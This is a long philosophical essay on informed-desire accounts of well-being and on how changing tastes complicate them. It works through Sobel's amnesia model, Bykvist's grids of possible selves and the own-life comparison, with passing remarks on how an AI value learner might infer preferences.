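In *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference satisfaction*, Armstrong also gives a counterexample that doesn't depend on any disturbance. A man wants apples today and will want oranges tomorrow, but today he wrongly believes that he will still want apples tomorrow. If the AI asks him which fruit to order for the next day, he sincerely answers "apples" and gets the wrong fruit. Armstrong considers this a strong practical argument for assessing preferences over time, though he adds that a present wish to follow one's changing tastes could in theory achieve the same result.

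Yudkowsky's procedure handles this case better than the question does. The man has a false belief about what he will feel like eating. Once the AI corrects that belief, he orders oranges, provided he wants to eat what he will feel like eating. The AI still needs some way to know that he will feel like oranges, such as a record of what he ate in other weeks.

We could even say that his taste never changes, because on both days he prefers apples unless he has been eating them all week. We could just as easily say that the woman has always had a taste for coffee that begins after twenty cups, which would make her acquired taste a fixed one. But the man has been through his cycle many times and is happy to follow it. The woman has never liked coffee, so she has no such experience to rely on.

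### The pineapple problem

The pineapple case is harder than the oranges case. The person in Sobel's example would love pineapple but has never tried it, and he needn't have any false beliefs about it. He may know that it is sweet and sharp, and not care. Sobel notes that the philosopher Bernard Williams required only that people avoid false beliefs, which this person already does. With r at 0 for pineapple and no useful side effects, the rerun model still doesn't choose it.

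A more generous version of the standard also adds true beliefs that the person lacks, including that he would love pineapple. If he wants to eat things he enjoys, learning this is much like learning about the bleach, because he learns about a means to something he already wants. Sobel considers reading his ice cream example this way, with the taster wanting enjoyment all along. The philosopher Donald Hubin defends a similar view, in which only the desires people actually have for things in themselves carry authority. Hubin takes someone's disappointment with what she thought she wanted as a sign that she never desired it for itself. Sobel grants that this makes relying on actual desires much more plausible.

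But Sobel wants preferences to respond to what an option is really like, including how it would feel, and a forecast of enjoyment doesn't convey that. Someone who hears that he would love pineapple learns how much he would enjoy it, but not what it tastes like. That seems to be enough for choosing fruit, and most people could decide if told they would like pineapple "about as much as you like mango." It is much less clear that it's enough for choosing between a life of music and a life with children, where people may care about what the enjoyment is like as well as how much of it there is. This is the main reason for letting the imagined person try the options.

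### When "you would come to like it" changes a preference

In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist (2007) explains why learning what they will later like affects some people and not others. He describes a bachelor who would prefer to be married. If the bachelor marries, he will adopt exacting standards for marriage and prefer to be single. If he stays single, he will still prefer marriage. In Yudkowsky's terms, the bachelor is muddled, like the man with the banana. Bykvist asks whether the bachelor would change his mind if he knew what he would prefer in each case.

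He might well ask what the point of being married is if he won't favour it. His desire is then conditional on its own persistence, meaning he wants to be married only if he would still want it once he was. But if he holds marriage sacred, he wants to be married whether or not he would go on wanting it, and the forecast gives him no reason to reconsider. Bykvist thinks ideals typically work like this. He wants to be honest and healthy in the future, even one in which he has become dishonest and lazy and no longer cares.

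Aversions divide in the same way. The woman avoids coffee only because it tastes nasty to her. If she hears that she would come to like it, her only remaining reason to avoid it is the unpleasant period before she does. A vegetarian who heard that he would come to like pepperoni could be appalled. Arbital's account includes, among the ways of failing to help, giving vegetarians pepperoni because it would taste best to them. LessWrong's *normative extrapolated volition* has a more extreme case, a pill that makes people want to kill. A person who imagines taking it should conclude that his later self would want to do something wrong, not that killing would then be right.

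A rough test is to ask the person to finish the sentence "Even if I came to like it, …". Most people have nothing to add about pineapple but a lot to add about the pill. An AI that treated their refusal of the pill as a mistaken prediction about what they would like would have misunderstood them.

Bykvist concludes that giving a person's possible selves full information resolves only some of their disagreements. It does so when their desires are conditional, but selves with different ideals can know all the same facts and still disagree. For example, a man who admires a frugal life might come to admire a lavish one after five years in a rich city. He would prefer to stay frugal if we corrected his beliefs before the move, but not if we corrected them afterwards. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) warns about this kind of dependence on timing, arguing that an AI aligned to someone's preferences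 at one moment may misrepresent their longer-term commitments.

### How much weight she gives to a liking she lacks

Many people fall between the bachelor who drops his wish and the believer who keeps it. They care somewhat about enjoyments that depend on a taste they don't have. Take the woman who grows to like coffee, and suppose she knows in advance how her taste will change. If she counts her later enjoyment in full, she comes out ahead from the fourteenth cup. If she counts it at half, because it would belong to a taste she has never missed, she comes out ahead only from the twentieth. If she gives it no weight, she never makes up the 10.5 units she loses on the unpleasant cups.

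These three women agree about coffee and about their own futures, so an AI has no false belief to correct. The procedure takes the weight from each woman's present values and gives three different answers. That seems acceptable for coffee, because a woman who says she has never missed it is probably not losing much.

Correcting beliefs is enough when people already care about what is at stake and words can convey the missing fact, as with bleach, medicines and tomorrow's fruit. It is also enough for many new tastes, as long as the person wants to enjoy things and doesn't much mind which things they are. It works least well for things people come to value for their own sake only after they have started doing them. Harsanyi's engineering student, told in his first week that mathematics would one day fascinate him, might still care only about building bridges. His informed preference, by this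 standard, would be to learn only as much mathematics as bridges require. The standard would be wrong in the same way about anyone whose best options depend on caring about something new, and the error would nearly always favour the life they already have.

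## Letting the imagined person try every option

An imagined person who had tried the options should be less biased towards the life she already has. Someone who had spent ten years as a mathematician and ten more building bridges could judge both careers from experience. Mill's test of competent judges is the best-known version of this idea. As Sobel states it, one option does more for a person's well-being than another if she is fully acquainted with both and, leaving morality aside, prefers the first for its own sake, whatever else is true of the two. Mill used this test to replace Bentham's view that a person's good just is the sensation of pleasure.

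Mill left morality out because people knowingly make sacrifices. A fully informed daughter may prefer nursing a difficult father for years to any alternative, even if it isn't the best life for her.

Mill also saw that experience can leave someone unable to judge. In *Utilitarianism*, he writes that the capacity for nobler feelings is easily lost in people whose work and company give them no chance to use it. He uses this to explain why some people who once loved the higher pleasures settle for lower ones. He doesn't count their preference, because they can no longer enjoy both. So a competent judge must have tried both pleasures and still be able to enjoy each. For many pairs of lives, it is doubtful that any such judge exists.

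### What a fair tasting controls for

With ice cream, such judges are easy to find. Clean palates and equal hunger make Sobel's tasting fair to each flavour, and varying the order corrects for any remaining bias, such as toothpaste spoiling the first spoonful. Experimenters can run the test double-blind, without needing an opinion on which flavour should win.

Suppose a taster would give vanilla 7 and chocolate 8 if she tasted each without having just eaten the other, but whichever she tastes second loses a point because her mouth is cold. If she tastes vanilla first, she gives both 7. If she tastes chocolate first, she gives chocolate 8 and vanilla 6. The averages are 6.5 for vanilla and 7.5 for chocolate, which keeps the correct ranking and the correct one-point gap.

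Suppose Anna is twenty and grew up in a strictly religious farming village. She can stay, marry and live as her parents do, praying before dawn and reading no novels. Or she can go to university in the capital, where she would learn languages, go to the theatre, make friends of every faith and probably lose her own faith. If she started either life as she is now, she would rate the devout life 8 and the city life 7. After a lifetime in the village, she would rate the city life 6, because guilt would make her enjoy it a little less. After a lifetime in the city, she couldn't get her faith back, and without it she would rate the devout life only 3.

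| How Anna tries the lives | Devout life | City life | Higher rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devout life first | 8 | 6 | devout |
| City life first | 3 | 7 | city |
| Average of the two orders | 5.5 | 6.5 | city |
| Fresh to each | 8 | 7 | devout |

Averaging the two orders puts the city ahead, although Anna would rate the village higher if she came fresh to both. The method worked for ice cream because each flavour did the same harm to the one after it. Here the city costs the devout life five points, and the devout life costs the city only one. (The table also assumes that a believer's 8 and an unbeliever's 7 belong on the same scale, which is far from obvious.)

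### Telling her, or letting her live the lives in turn

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), Sobel argues that defining a person's good by what she would prefer if fully informed is unworkable. As crazy88 and the co-author reconstruct his argument, it starts from the claims that a person can evaluate some lives only by experiencing them, and that experiencing one life can leave her unable to experience another without bias.

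People can rank many lives without living them. Anna doesn't need to spend a year in prison to know she would rather spend it on the farm. But an account of what a person's good consists in has to cover every life open to her, so Sobel's argument only requires that some of those lives can't be conveyed by description.

If he is right about those, no report, however long, would inform Anna well enough. If a friend told her about the theatre, she would picture something like the nativity play at church. As with the pineapple, she wouldn't learn what the theatre is like from a forecast of how much she would enjoy it, and she wants to know whether what she would enjoy is worth leaving home for.

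She could instead live the lives one after another, remembering each as she goes. The table already shows the problem with this. Sobel's example is a person's possible first kisses. To be fully informed, she would have to know what each would be like, but after several she can't experience another as someone who has never kissed anyone. Anna's first night at the theatre has the same problem. She also has far more than two possible lives, since ten yes-or-no decisions can produce 1,024. Each life she tries could slightly distort her experience of the next.

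### The amnesia model

A natural repair is to make every life her first. Sobel considers the amnesia model the most plausible way to give the imagined person the experience she needs. Applied to Anna, it goes like this:

1. Start with Anna as she is at twenty.
2. Let her live one of her possible lives to its end.
3. Make her forget it, and return her to the start.
4. Repeat this until she has lived every life.
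5. Give her back all the memories together, and ask which life she prefers.

Step 3 has to erase Anna's memories and also restore the tastes and convictions she had at twenty. Someone who forgot her twenty cups of coffee might still like coffee, because habituation and conditioning don't depend on remembering how they came about. In the notation used for the coffee drinker, the reset takes Anna from (K+, T′) back to (K, T). The thought experiment allows this, and it does let her encounter each life fresh.

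The problem arises at step 5, when Anna has the knowledge from every life and we have to decide which tastes she has. If she has the tastes she had at twenty, she remembers loving the theatre for forty years but finds it frivolous. If she has the tastes from her last life, the order of the lives matters again. A mixture of tastes would need a rule for mixing them, and would make her unlike anyone Anna could have become.

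Sobel's objection about sudden recall is closely related. Living a life from one point of view may be quite unlike suddenly remembering it from a very different one. Suppose that in the devout life Anna sat with her dying mother, certain that they would meet again. Her restored memory may be accurate in every detail, but she now also remembers decades of regarding that belief as a comforting story. She can no longer feel the certainty that did much to make the hour bearable.

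She could avoid this by writing down a rating at the end of each life, before she forgets it. That would preserve the 8 and the 7. But then no one would compare the two lives while remembering both, which was the purpose of the amnesia model. The ratings would come from two very different women, and we would need some other reason to trust the comparison.

Sobel also thinks the process might drive her insane. We could stipulate that she stays sane, but crazy88 and the co-author point out that anyone similar enough to Anna to speak for her might go mad, in which case the stipulation would leave nobody to consult. On its own, this objection seems weaker than the one about recall, because it depends on how much a human mind can remember and withstand, and an imagined person needn't have the same limits. But the more we strengthen her mind, the less obvious it is that we can learn anything about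 Anna from her preferences.

His last objection to the informed judge is that, after experiencing perfection, she might decide that the actual Anna would be better off dead. People might think the same about their own future after an accident that badly damaged their minds. The judgement would reflect how much the judge had lost, but Anna, who has never experienced perfection, may be quite content. Railton's device of asking what the informed self wants for the actual self doesn't help, since the informed Anna finds the actual Anna's life intolerable. A better repair would be to correct the way the judge evaluates losses. People tend to feel a loss about twice as strongly as an equal gain, and a judge without that tendency could consider how each life goes for Anna without treating Anna's actual life as a loss. The judge would still need an accurate sense of how much Anna's pleasures mean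 to Anna.

We must also choose which Anna to start from. Her outlook will change as she ages, so an informed version built from Anna at twenty might disagree with one built from Anna at fifty. Sobel calls this the problem of too many voices. Picking one age looks arbitrary, and it would take a good argument to show that all the versions agree. crazy88 and the co-author would let many versions vote and trade with one another, but then we must decide how much influence each should get.

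### Whether the informed woman can speak for Anna

Rosati's objections concern the informed person's authority, and would apply even if she stayed sane and remembered everything clearly. Norlin (1995) illustrates the first objection with a person who freely tells friends about their faults and doesn't notice that it hurts them. The informed version of this person would need empathy that the actual person lacks in order to grasp the hurt fully. Rosati holds that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about, and the actual person may not care what the more empathetic version wants. Norlin compares this to someone who hates chocolate, who needn't order black bottom pie just because "some imaginary chocolate-obsessed self" wants it.

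The comparison is fair if the adviser is only passing on a craving of her own. It is less fair if the chocolate-hater would like more things to enjoy and she knows he would come to love the pie. Norlin leaves open the empirical question of whether ordinary people would care what such an adviser wanted for them. Sobel observes that travellers happily ask locals where to eat, and that it would be odd to refuse because the desires they might form in response seem alien. But a traveller can assume that the local likes good food in roughly the way she does, while Anna can't make a similar assumption about an adviser who has spent whole lifetimes without God.

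Rosati then doubts that the adviser is possible. A life of sympathetic attention to others develops sensibilities that a life of resolute obtuseness suppresses, whereas choosing between licorice and peach ice cream doesn't change what the chooser likes. An adviser who fully appreciated both lives would have to be so "chameleon-like", in Norlin's word, that she would have no personality of her own on which to base a preference. Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such a person is hard to imagine, and I think Norlin is right on that limited point.

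People who have lost or found a faith have opinions about both ways of living, but they judge both from the perspective of one, and it is often easy to tell which.

Don Loeb's doubts, also from 1995, are similar. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, quotes his remark that a fully informed counterpart would differ so much from the subject that it is "hard to see how his motivations" could bear on the subject's good. Loeb's doubt extends even to what the counterpart wants for the subject. Robert Noggle, in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, says the intuition behind all such accounts is that we should judge a person's life by standards that are not completely alien to her own ends. If Loeb is right, the account undermines its own appeal, because relying on an adviser with alien ends is no better than using a stranger's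 list of what is good for people.

One reply draws on the ideals people already have. Rosati objects that full-information accounts identify a person with her current motivations, and so can't properly address what kind of person to be. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers that a person's ideals are among her motivations. If Anna is narrow-minded but admires people who aren't, then an adviser whom experience has made more open-minded is closer to what Anna wants to be, so Anna has some reason to listen. The reply helps much less if Anna admires steadfast faith.

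Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, finds a different limit on what Railton's adviser can recommend. The adviser can't want Anna to want something it would be irrational for her to want, so Anna must have some rational way to acquire the desire. What the adviser can reasonably want for Anna therefore depends on what the adviser could reliably convey to her. This is awkward for anyone who gave the adviser experience because words were not enough. The adviser may know exactly what a life of theatres and foreign friends is like, but she has to get Anna to want it through something Anna can understand at twenty. The adviser could ask Anna to trust her, but Anna would then need a reason to do so.

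### Settling for less than full information

Some defenders of the definition accept that the informed judge is imperfect but deny that this matters much. One reply is that if the subject is vague, the answers may need to be vague too. The word "bald" is still useful even though it doesn't classify every head. If some well-informed versions of Anna favour the village and others favour the city, perhaps neither life is better for her, and a good definition should leave them unranked.

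That seems quite plausible for Anna. It wouldn't mean the two lives are equally good, because then a slightly larger room in the capital would be enough to decide between them, and it obviously wouldn't be. But the unranked pairs would tend to be those whose options change people's tastes most, and those are often the choices people most want help with.

crazy88 and the co-author make a different reply on behalf of coherent extrapolated volition. Sobel and Rosati were criticizing definitions of a person's good, and a definition has to give a plausible answer in every case. A procedure that an AI uses to find out what is good for someone only has to be accurate enough. This lowers the standard considerably, and reasonably so. It also means that someone who uses the procedure needs another way to tell when it has gone wrong, since its verdicts no longer settle what is good for Anna. And it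 has a cost that a purely imaginary trial doesn't. To run the procedure well, an AI might have to simulate Anna in great detail, and crazy88 and the co-author worry that such simulations could themselves be beings to whom we have responsibilities. In that case, finding out that one of her possible lives is miserable might involve making somebody live it.

Defenders can also point out that all comparison is imperfect. Nobody tastes chocolate and vanilla at the same moment, and people compare this year's job with last year's from memory, often reliably. Requiring Anna to appreciate both lives fully and simultaneously would rule out ordinary judgements that we trust. This answers part of Rosati's second objection well, but it helps less with sudden recall, because the errors there all run in one direction. A woman who has lost her faith will tend to underrate the life that depended on it, however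 often she revisits the memory.

The comparison would be easier if we asked her only which life felt better while she was living it, because her answer would depend less on her present values. But Anna may care about more than how her life feels. If she believes that God exists and wants her in the village, she won't accept that a more enjoyable life in the capital is better for her. A judge who reported only on enjoyment would leave out her main reason for staying.

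Fumagalli's defence doesn't require full information. He separates ideal preferences, which people would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities, from informed preferences, which they can form from accurate information and considered judgement. He regards the ideal version as untenable, and says the criticisms he quotes from Sobel, Rosati and Loeb don't bear directly on the informed one. Norlin had similarly suggested that "full information" could mean everything the person is capable of knowing, and thought Rosati might accept the result. For Fumagalli, information comes in degrees, and how much is needed can vary with the person and the choice. A few sips might be enough to judge a drink, while Anna might need a term in the capital and long conversations with people who left the village and came back.

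Fumagalli uses a rule from the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel to show that informed preferences can be identified in practice. Under this rule, one option is better for a person than another if she never chooses the second when the first is available. If her choices vary with circumstances that don't themselves affect her welfare, the rule ranks neither option above the other, unless some of the choices rest on a demonstrable mistake about the options. Even without a ranking, an economist can often put bounds on what something is worth to her. If the most she would pay for a ticket varies between $10 and $14 depending on how the seller describes it, she benefits from getting it for $8.

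But suppose that Anna chooses the village before her term in the capital and the capital after it. If the term corrected a mistake about city life, only the second choice counts. If it changed her tastes, she made no mistake the first time, and the rule doesn't determine which choice counts. The same problem arises for the coffee drinker from the earlier table. A cup was worth −3 to her at first and 2 later, and a range from −3 to 2 doesn't settle whether to pour it. Fumagalli says that his conditions on informed preferences don't concern the psychological process that forms them. He therefore doesn't have to imagine a perfectly rational agent inside each person, but Anna's preferences before and after the term could both qualify. Requiring less information avoids the problems of the thousand lives and the amnesia, but not the problem of changing tastes.

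### Why idealize at all

The philosopher David Enoch asked in 2005 why anyone who thinks that desires make things good should want to improve the desires first. Sobel's 2009 article is a reply to him. Enoch compares idealizing a person to checking the battery in a watch. Checking it makes sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct and the battery wouldn't matter. Similarly, people who correct Anna's desires seem to assume that there is already a fact about what is good for her, which her desires may not match. But their own view is that her desires create that fact. Enoch concludes that they have a natural reason to rely on actual desires, which leads to bad answers, and no good reason to rely on idealized ones. He makes an exception for those who openly propose to revise how we ordinarily think about value.

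Sobel answers that the idealization tracks independent facts, namely facts about what the options are like. The village preacher has told Anna about the capital, and her aversion is to the city he describes in his sermons. Her desire would be a response to the city itself only if she formed or kept it with an accurate understanding of the place. Following Sidgwick, Sobel wants her to have a "perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual". He adds that no one trying to rig the answers would have picked a fully informed judge, because it is so hard to know what such a judge would want.

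This seems a good reply to Enoch, and it works well for ice cream. It is harder to apply to Anna, because what the theatre would be like for her depends on her tastes. She would find it frivolous with her present tastes but thrilling with those she might acquire. A perfect forecast could include both facts, but she would still have to react to it with one set of tastes or the other. Sobel also accepts that an idealization loses this justification to the extent that it can't provide the forecast. He argued in 1994 that no idealization can provide it for every life, so his reply to Enoch makes that argument more important. He still considers informed-desire accounts the most plausible available, though he grants that serious objections to them remain.

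Arthur Ripstein, another critic whom Sobel discusses, says that there are many ways to idealize someone and that we can't choose between them without looking at the results. He thinks that looking at the results requires an independent standard. Sobel replies that accuracy can guide the choice, as it does when experimenters design a fair tasting. Accuracy rules out a lot, such as informing Anna with propaganda from either side, but it doesn't determine how old she should be at the start, which life she should try first, or which tastes she should have when the memories return.

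People who disagree about Anna's future may also disagree about how she should decide. A village elder might want her to decide after a month of prayer, and a friend in the capital might want her to decide after a year of travel and argument. Each sincerely believes that the other's method would cloud her judgement. If we let Anna pick, she will probably trust the elder, so the outlook we wanted to examine will have determined how we examine it. We could ask what she would pick if she were better informed, but we would first have to decide how to inform her. It wouldn't help much if she recommended a year abroad after spending one there, because she would very likely have recommended prayer after a month of prayer.

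The choice of method matters less when reasonable methods agree. Both the elder's Anna and the friend's Anna might want the real Anna to visit the capital before she marries, and a helper could act on that without deciding which of them to believe. But if they disagree about whether she should stay there, whoever chooses the method also largely decides which life to choose for her.

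## Choosing whose evaluation counts when each possible life brings its own tastes

Suppose the amnesia model works, so that the Anna of the village and the Anna of the capital are both fully informed. They still disagree about which life is better, because their tastes and convictions differ. We could let each rate only her own life. Bykvist supports this by arguing that how good a person's life is for her does not depend on how her other possible selves would rate it.

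In Bykvist's own, gentler example, a philosopher can take a teaching post in Oxford or move to Sweden and play folk music on the fiddle for a living. He will prefer whichever life he chooses, and if he goes to Oxford he will have no taste for intricate polska tunes. Bykvist calls the opposite problem the unmarried person's dilemma. A bachelor's standards for marriage will rise as soon as he marries, so he will prefer whichever life he doesn't choose.

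People who think some lives are objectively worthier than others also face this problem. Many of them would let preference break the tie between two equally worthy lives, so they must still decide which self's preference counts.

### A grid of selves and lives

Bykvist sets out such cases in a grid. Each row shows how one possible self rates all the lives, and each column shows how all the selves rate one life. These are his numbers for a choice like the philosopher's:

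| | Philosopher's life | Fiddler's life |
|---|---|---|
| Philosopher's ratings | 0 | −2 |
| Fiddler's ratings | 6 | 8 |

A positive number means this self favours the life, a negative number means he disfavours it, and 0 means he is indifferent. He prefers whichever life has the higher number in his row. Here the philosopher is indifferent to his own life and would dislike the fiddler's, while the fiddler likes both but prefers his own.

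The zero matters because a person can prefer something without favouring it. Most people would rather not have a headache, but they take no delight in not having one. If satisfying a preference always benefited someone, we could improve his life by giving him new aversions and making sure nothing triggered them. Bykvist therefore says that things are good for a person when he favours them, which roughly means he is drawn to them, glad of them or sees them in a good light.

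To simplify, he assumes that each self keeps the same attitudes for life, that all the lives are equally long, and that the ratings cover whole lives rather than parts of them. He also assumes that the attitudes have already passed whatever tests of information, rationality and autonomy a theory might impose.

### Two principles that contradict each other

Two principles seem hard to deny. The first, which Bykvist calls World-Bound Well-Being, is that a life is good for a person exactly when she would favour it while leading it. The second, Dominance, is that one life is better for her than another if she would prefer it whichever of the two she led.

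Now suppose a woman could become a librarian or a chef, and give the two selves the numbers from Bykvist's main example:

| | Librarian's life | Chef's life |
|---|---|---|
| Librarian's ratings | 0 | −2 |
| Chef's ratings | 8 | 6 |

1. As a librarian she would rate her own life 0. She wouldn't favour it, so by World-Bound Well-Being it isn't good for her.
2. As a chef she would rate her own life 6. She would favour it, so it is good for her.
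3. A life that isn't good for her can't be better for her than one that is, so the librarian's life is not the better one.
4. But the librarian prefers the librarian's life (0 to −2), and so does the chef (8 to 6). By Dominance, the librarian's life is the better one.

The argument uses only the order of the numbers within each row and whether they are above zero. It doesn't require a common scale of strength for the librarian's 0 and the chef's 6, so refusing to compare different selves' feelings doesn't avoid the contradiction.

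Dominance gets into trouble by itself once there are three lives. Let the woman also have the chance to become a sailor, and suppose her possible selves rank the lives like this:

| Self | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Librarian | sailor | librarian | chef |
| Chef | librarian | chef | sailor |
| Sailor | chef | sailor | librarian |

The librarian and the chef both rank the librarian's life above the chef's, so by Dominance it is better. By the same principle, the chef's life is better than the sailor's, because the chef and the sailor both rank it higher, and the sailor's life is better than the librarian's, because the sailor and the librarian both rank it higher. The resulting ranking is circular, even though each self's own ranking is consistent. Whichever life a woman chose, another would be better by Dominance.

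### Rules that don't resolve the disagreement

More information won't reconcile selves who have different ideals. They would all agree if ideal desires were defined as those of a person who knows what is objectively worth wanting and wants nothing else. But Bykvist points out that their desires would then play no part in determining which life was better, because the objective facts would settle it. If two lives were equally worthy, the ideal self would be indifferent between them.

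We might instead say that a life is better or worse only relative to one of the woman's possible selves. Relative to the librarian neither life is good, and relative to the chef both are, but the librarian's life is better relative to either. These evaluations are consistent, but the woman wanted to know which life would be better for her, and we have told her only what each self thinks.

Another rule is to use the tastes the person actually ends up with. Under this rule, Oxford is better for the philosopher if he goes to Oxford, and Sweden is better if he goes to Sweden. He would have to know where he will go before he could work out where he should go, and by then he would have nothing left to deliberate about. The problem is worse for the bachelor, who would endorse neither marriage nor single life once he was in it, so advice to choose a life he will endorse rules out both.

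In a variant, people's actual preferences set the standard for every possible life. If the man is actually a philosopher, his philosopher's tastes determine how well his life as a fiddler in Sweden would have gone, however different his character would have been there. That loses much of the appeal of a preference-based account, which was supposed to adapt to the person living the life. It also provides no standard for a child whom a couple might have had but didn't, because such a child has no actual preferences.

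Many economists would give up World-Bound Well-Being and consider only a person's preferences between lives. Bykvist replies with a case in which a person would detest both lives, at −20 each, if he lived the first, and love both, at 20 each, if he lived the second. He would have no preference between them in either life, so a rule based only on preferences must rank them equally, even though he would hate living the first and love living the second.

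Averaging all the selves' ratings of each life gives the same answer here, because each column contains a −20 and a 20 and averages 0. But it also counts selves who should not be part of the comparison. Suppose a man could be a dentist or a gardener, and both selves would rate dentistry 0 and gardening 20. Gardening looks clearly better. If we add a third possible self, a soldier who would rate dentistry 50 and gardening 5, the averages become about 16.7 for dentistry and 15 for gardening. Dentistry now ranks higher because of the ratings of a soldier the man may never become. If we count every self he could conceivably have been, the ratings presumably cancel out, since for each self who would love a life, another would hate it just as much.

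The last family of rules subtracts something for regret. In its simplest form, the value of a life is the person's rating of it minus the gap between that rating and the highest one in the same row. This can break ties sensibly. If two selves would each rate their own life 5, but one of them would rate the other life 10, then the regretful one's life is worth 5 − 5 = 0 and the contented one's is still worth 5. But suppose the dentist would rate soldiering 0 and the gardener would rate it 100. The dentist's life is then worth 0 − 20 = −20, and the gardener's is worth 20 − 80 = −60. The gardener loves his life, yet under this rule it is bad for him, and worse than dentistry, because he would love another life more, even though that life may not have been open to him.

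Bykvist also thinks that this subtraction counts regret twice. A woman who is satisfied with her career may deeply regret never writing the book she had in mind, and that regret already lowers her rating of her life as a whole. Some versions of the rule also count unsatisfied preferences that cause no regret. Bykvist answers that "the absence of a good does not make a bad." These versions are even odder, because they imply that someone living the best life she can imagine is worse off for having missed her second choice.

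### Letting each self rate only its own life

Bykvist's solution is to read the grid along its diagonal, from top left to bottom right. On this own-life comparison, one life is better for a person than another if she would favour the first while leading it more than she would favour the second while leading it. A life she would favour is better than one she would be indifferent to, and either is better than one she would dislike. This comparison keeps World-Bound Well-Being and gives up Dominance.

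The chef's life (6) is therefore better than the librarian's (0), though both selves would have disagreed. In the first grid, the philosopher should go to Sweden, because the fiddler would rate his own life 8 and the philosopher would rate his own 0. A life that someone would love at 20 beats one he would detest at −20. The three-way circle can't arise, because each life gets a single number and numbers can be ranked.

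In Bykvist's grid for this kind of case, the bachelor would rate marriage −2 and single life 0 if he married, but marriage 8 and single life 6 if he stayed single. The own-life comparison sets the −2 against the 6 and so favors staying single, which is more surprising because he will then always think he would have been happier married. His 8 for marriage reflects the relaxed standards he has while single, which he would lose soon after the wedding. Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for Changing Selves*, had already concluded from the dilemma that how someone would have felt about a life he never led is irrelevant to how good that life would be for him.

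That seems right where the ratings mostly reflect enjoyment, but less obviously right about ideals. The own-life comparison gives no weight to Bykvist's wish to stay honest, because only the dishonest self rates the dishonest life. He could reply that the wish concerns what sort of man he should be, not how well off he is. The reply is fair enough, but it means a person could follow the own-life comparison and end up with a life he would now be ashamed of.

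The rule also needs a common measure of how strongly different selves favour their lives. It compares village Anna's 8 for the village with city Anna's 7 for the city, so it favours returning to the village. Doubling both of city Anna's ratings, from 3 and 7 to 6 and 14, leaves her preferences unchanged, but the rule then favours the city. Her preferences alone therefore can't determine which life is better, and something else has to fix the size of the units. Strohmaier and Messerli report a similar objection by the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs, that the utilities of standard decision theory don't contain enough information to compare one person's with another's.

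Bykvist answers that people make such comparisons all the time, as when they say that Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath. He adds that anyone who wants to compare the strength of different selves' preferences needs such comparisons too, and that favouring something can be understood as preferring it to something one is indifferent to. Even without common units, the rule can still rank one life above another if the person living the first would favour it and the person living the second would dislike it. But it can't choose between two lives that both suit the people living them, as Anna's do.

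### The self who is easy to please

If each possible life is rated by the self who would live it, a person can raise a life's rating by changing her tastes to suit that life. Heathwood (2024), in *From the Perspective of Prudence*, discusses a case from the philosopher Dale Dorsey. Faith, an Air Force pilot, has long wanted to be an astronaut and has the skill and training for it. She can take the last set of tests, or she can swallow a pill that will permanently make her prefer to remain a pilot. After the pill, she would value being a pilot just as much as she would otherwise have valued being an astronaut. Under the own-life comparison, the two options tie, and a slightly stronger pill would make taking it the better option.

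Dorsey agrees that Faith would be equally well off either way, but thinks taking the pill would be imprudent. He argues that her future contentment as a pilot can't count in favour of taking it, because that contentment gives her a reason only if she takes it. Heathwood finds this argument appealing but rejects it. Suppose there is no pill, and Faith would come to prefer staying a pilot if she thought about it a little longer, without learning anything new. Dorsey's argument would imply that thinking longer is a mistake, which is hard to believe.

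Heathwood suspects that other things influence our judgment of the original case, such as distrust of mind-altering drugs, Faith's old ambition and the prestige of space travel, so he constructs a case without them. A man named Riesen must paint his house white or grey. He now prefers white, but he would come to prefer grey if he kept thinking about it, and he will always be happy with whichever he picks. It doesn't seem to matter at all whether he stops thinking now.

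This is a good reply to Dorsey, whose argument doesn't depend on how long Faith has wanted to go into space. But Riesen has nothing invested in white paint, whereas Faith may feel that the pill would take away something she has spent years on. His case shows that people can sometimes let a choice change their preferences without making a mistake, but Faith may still have reason to hesitate.

In *The Desire Machine*, Forrester (2024) considers an extreme case of fitting desires to circumstances, in which a minor operation makes a person want everything that actually happens. She is never frustrated again, but she also loses any motive to change things and sinks into lethargy. Forrester thinks that she is plainly not better off, and that judging a change of desire by the desires it produces ends up recommending this operation. If someone could acquire either a wish to go to Mars or a wish to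 take up woodworking, it seems sensible to acquire the wish to take up woodworking, because he can satisfy it. By the same reasoning, the best wishes to acquire are those that are already satisfied. Forrester notes that Bykvist's 2006 principle resembles the principle of choosing the more feasible desire, although Bykvist's isn't about feasibility.

If the woman leaves the operating theatre delighted with her life, she may rate it 10. The own-life comparison must then rank it above a busy, frustrating life that the person living it would rate 7. A value learner that scored each future by the tastes people would have in it would have the same weakness.

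Ceasing to mind things isn't enough to win the own-life comparison, though, because it favours the easily pleased only when they are very pleased. A man who no longer notices how dull his job is may have moved from −3 to 0, but his life still ranks below that of someone who favours a demanding job at 5.

Bykvist could reply that his rule applies only to attitudes that have passed tests such as autonomy, which surgically installed desires would presumably fail. Forrester considers a related defence, that people should change their desires only in ways that extend the desires they already have. This would rule out the operation, but it would also rule out growing up, since an adult's desires are hardly a coherent extension of a five-year-old's. Even if the defence explains why the woman shouldn't have the operation, it doesn't show that she would be worse off afterwards.

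Forrester's solution gives more weight to satisfied desires that are fitting, that is, desires for things worth wanting. Applied to whole lives, a rating of 10 with a weight of 0.2 comes to 2, and a rating of 7 with a weight of 0.8 comes to 5.6, so the frustrating life is better. What is fitting can vary with the individual (dog food is fitting for a dog to want), but it doesn't depend only on what the individual wants. Forrester accepts that this abandons the view that a person's desires alone determine what is good for her. Bykvist's rule could include such a standard, since he allows that it may apply only between lives that are equally worth wanting. But someone then has to judge which lives those are, which is easy enough with the lethargic woman and much harder with Anna, because her two selves disagree about it.

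### Good for the later self, bad for the earlier one

Most people who learn to be content with little have lived for years with few options and stopped wanting what they couldn't have. Philosophers call the results adaptive preferences. If we dismissed these preferences as damage, we would be telling contented people that the things they care about do them no good.

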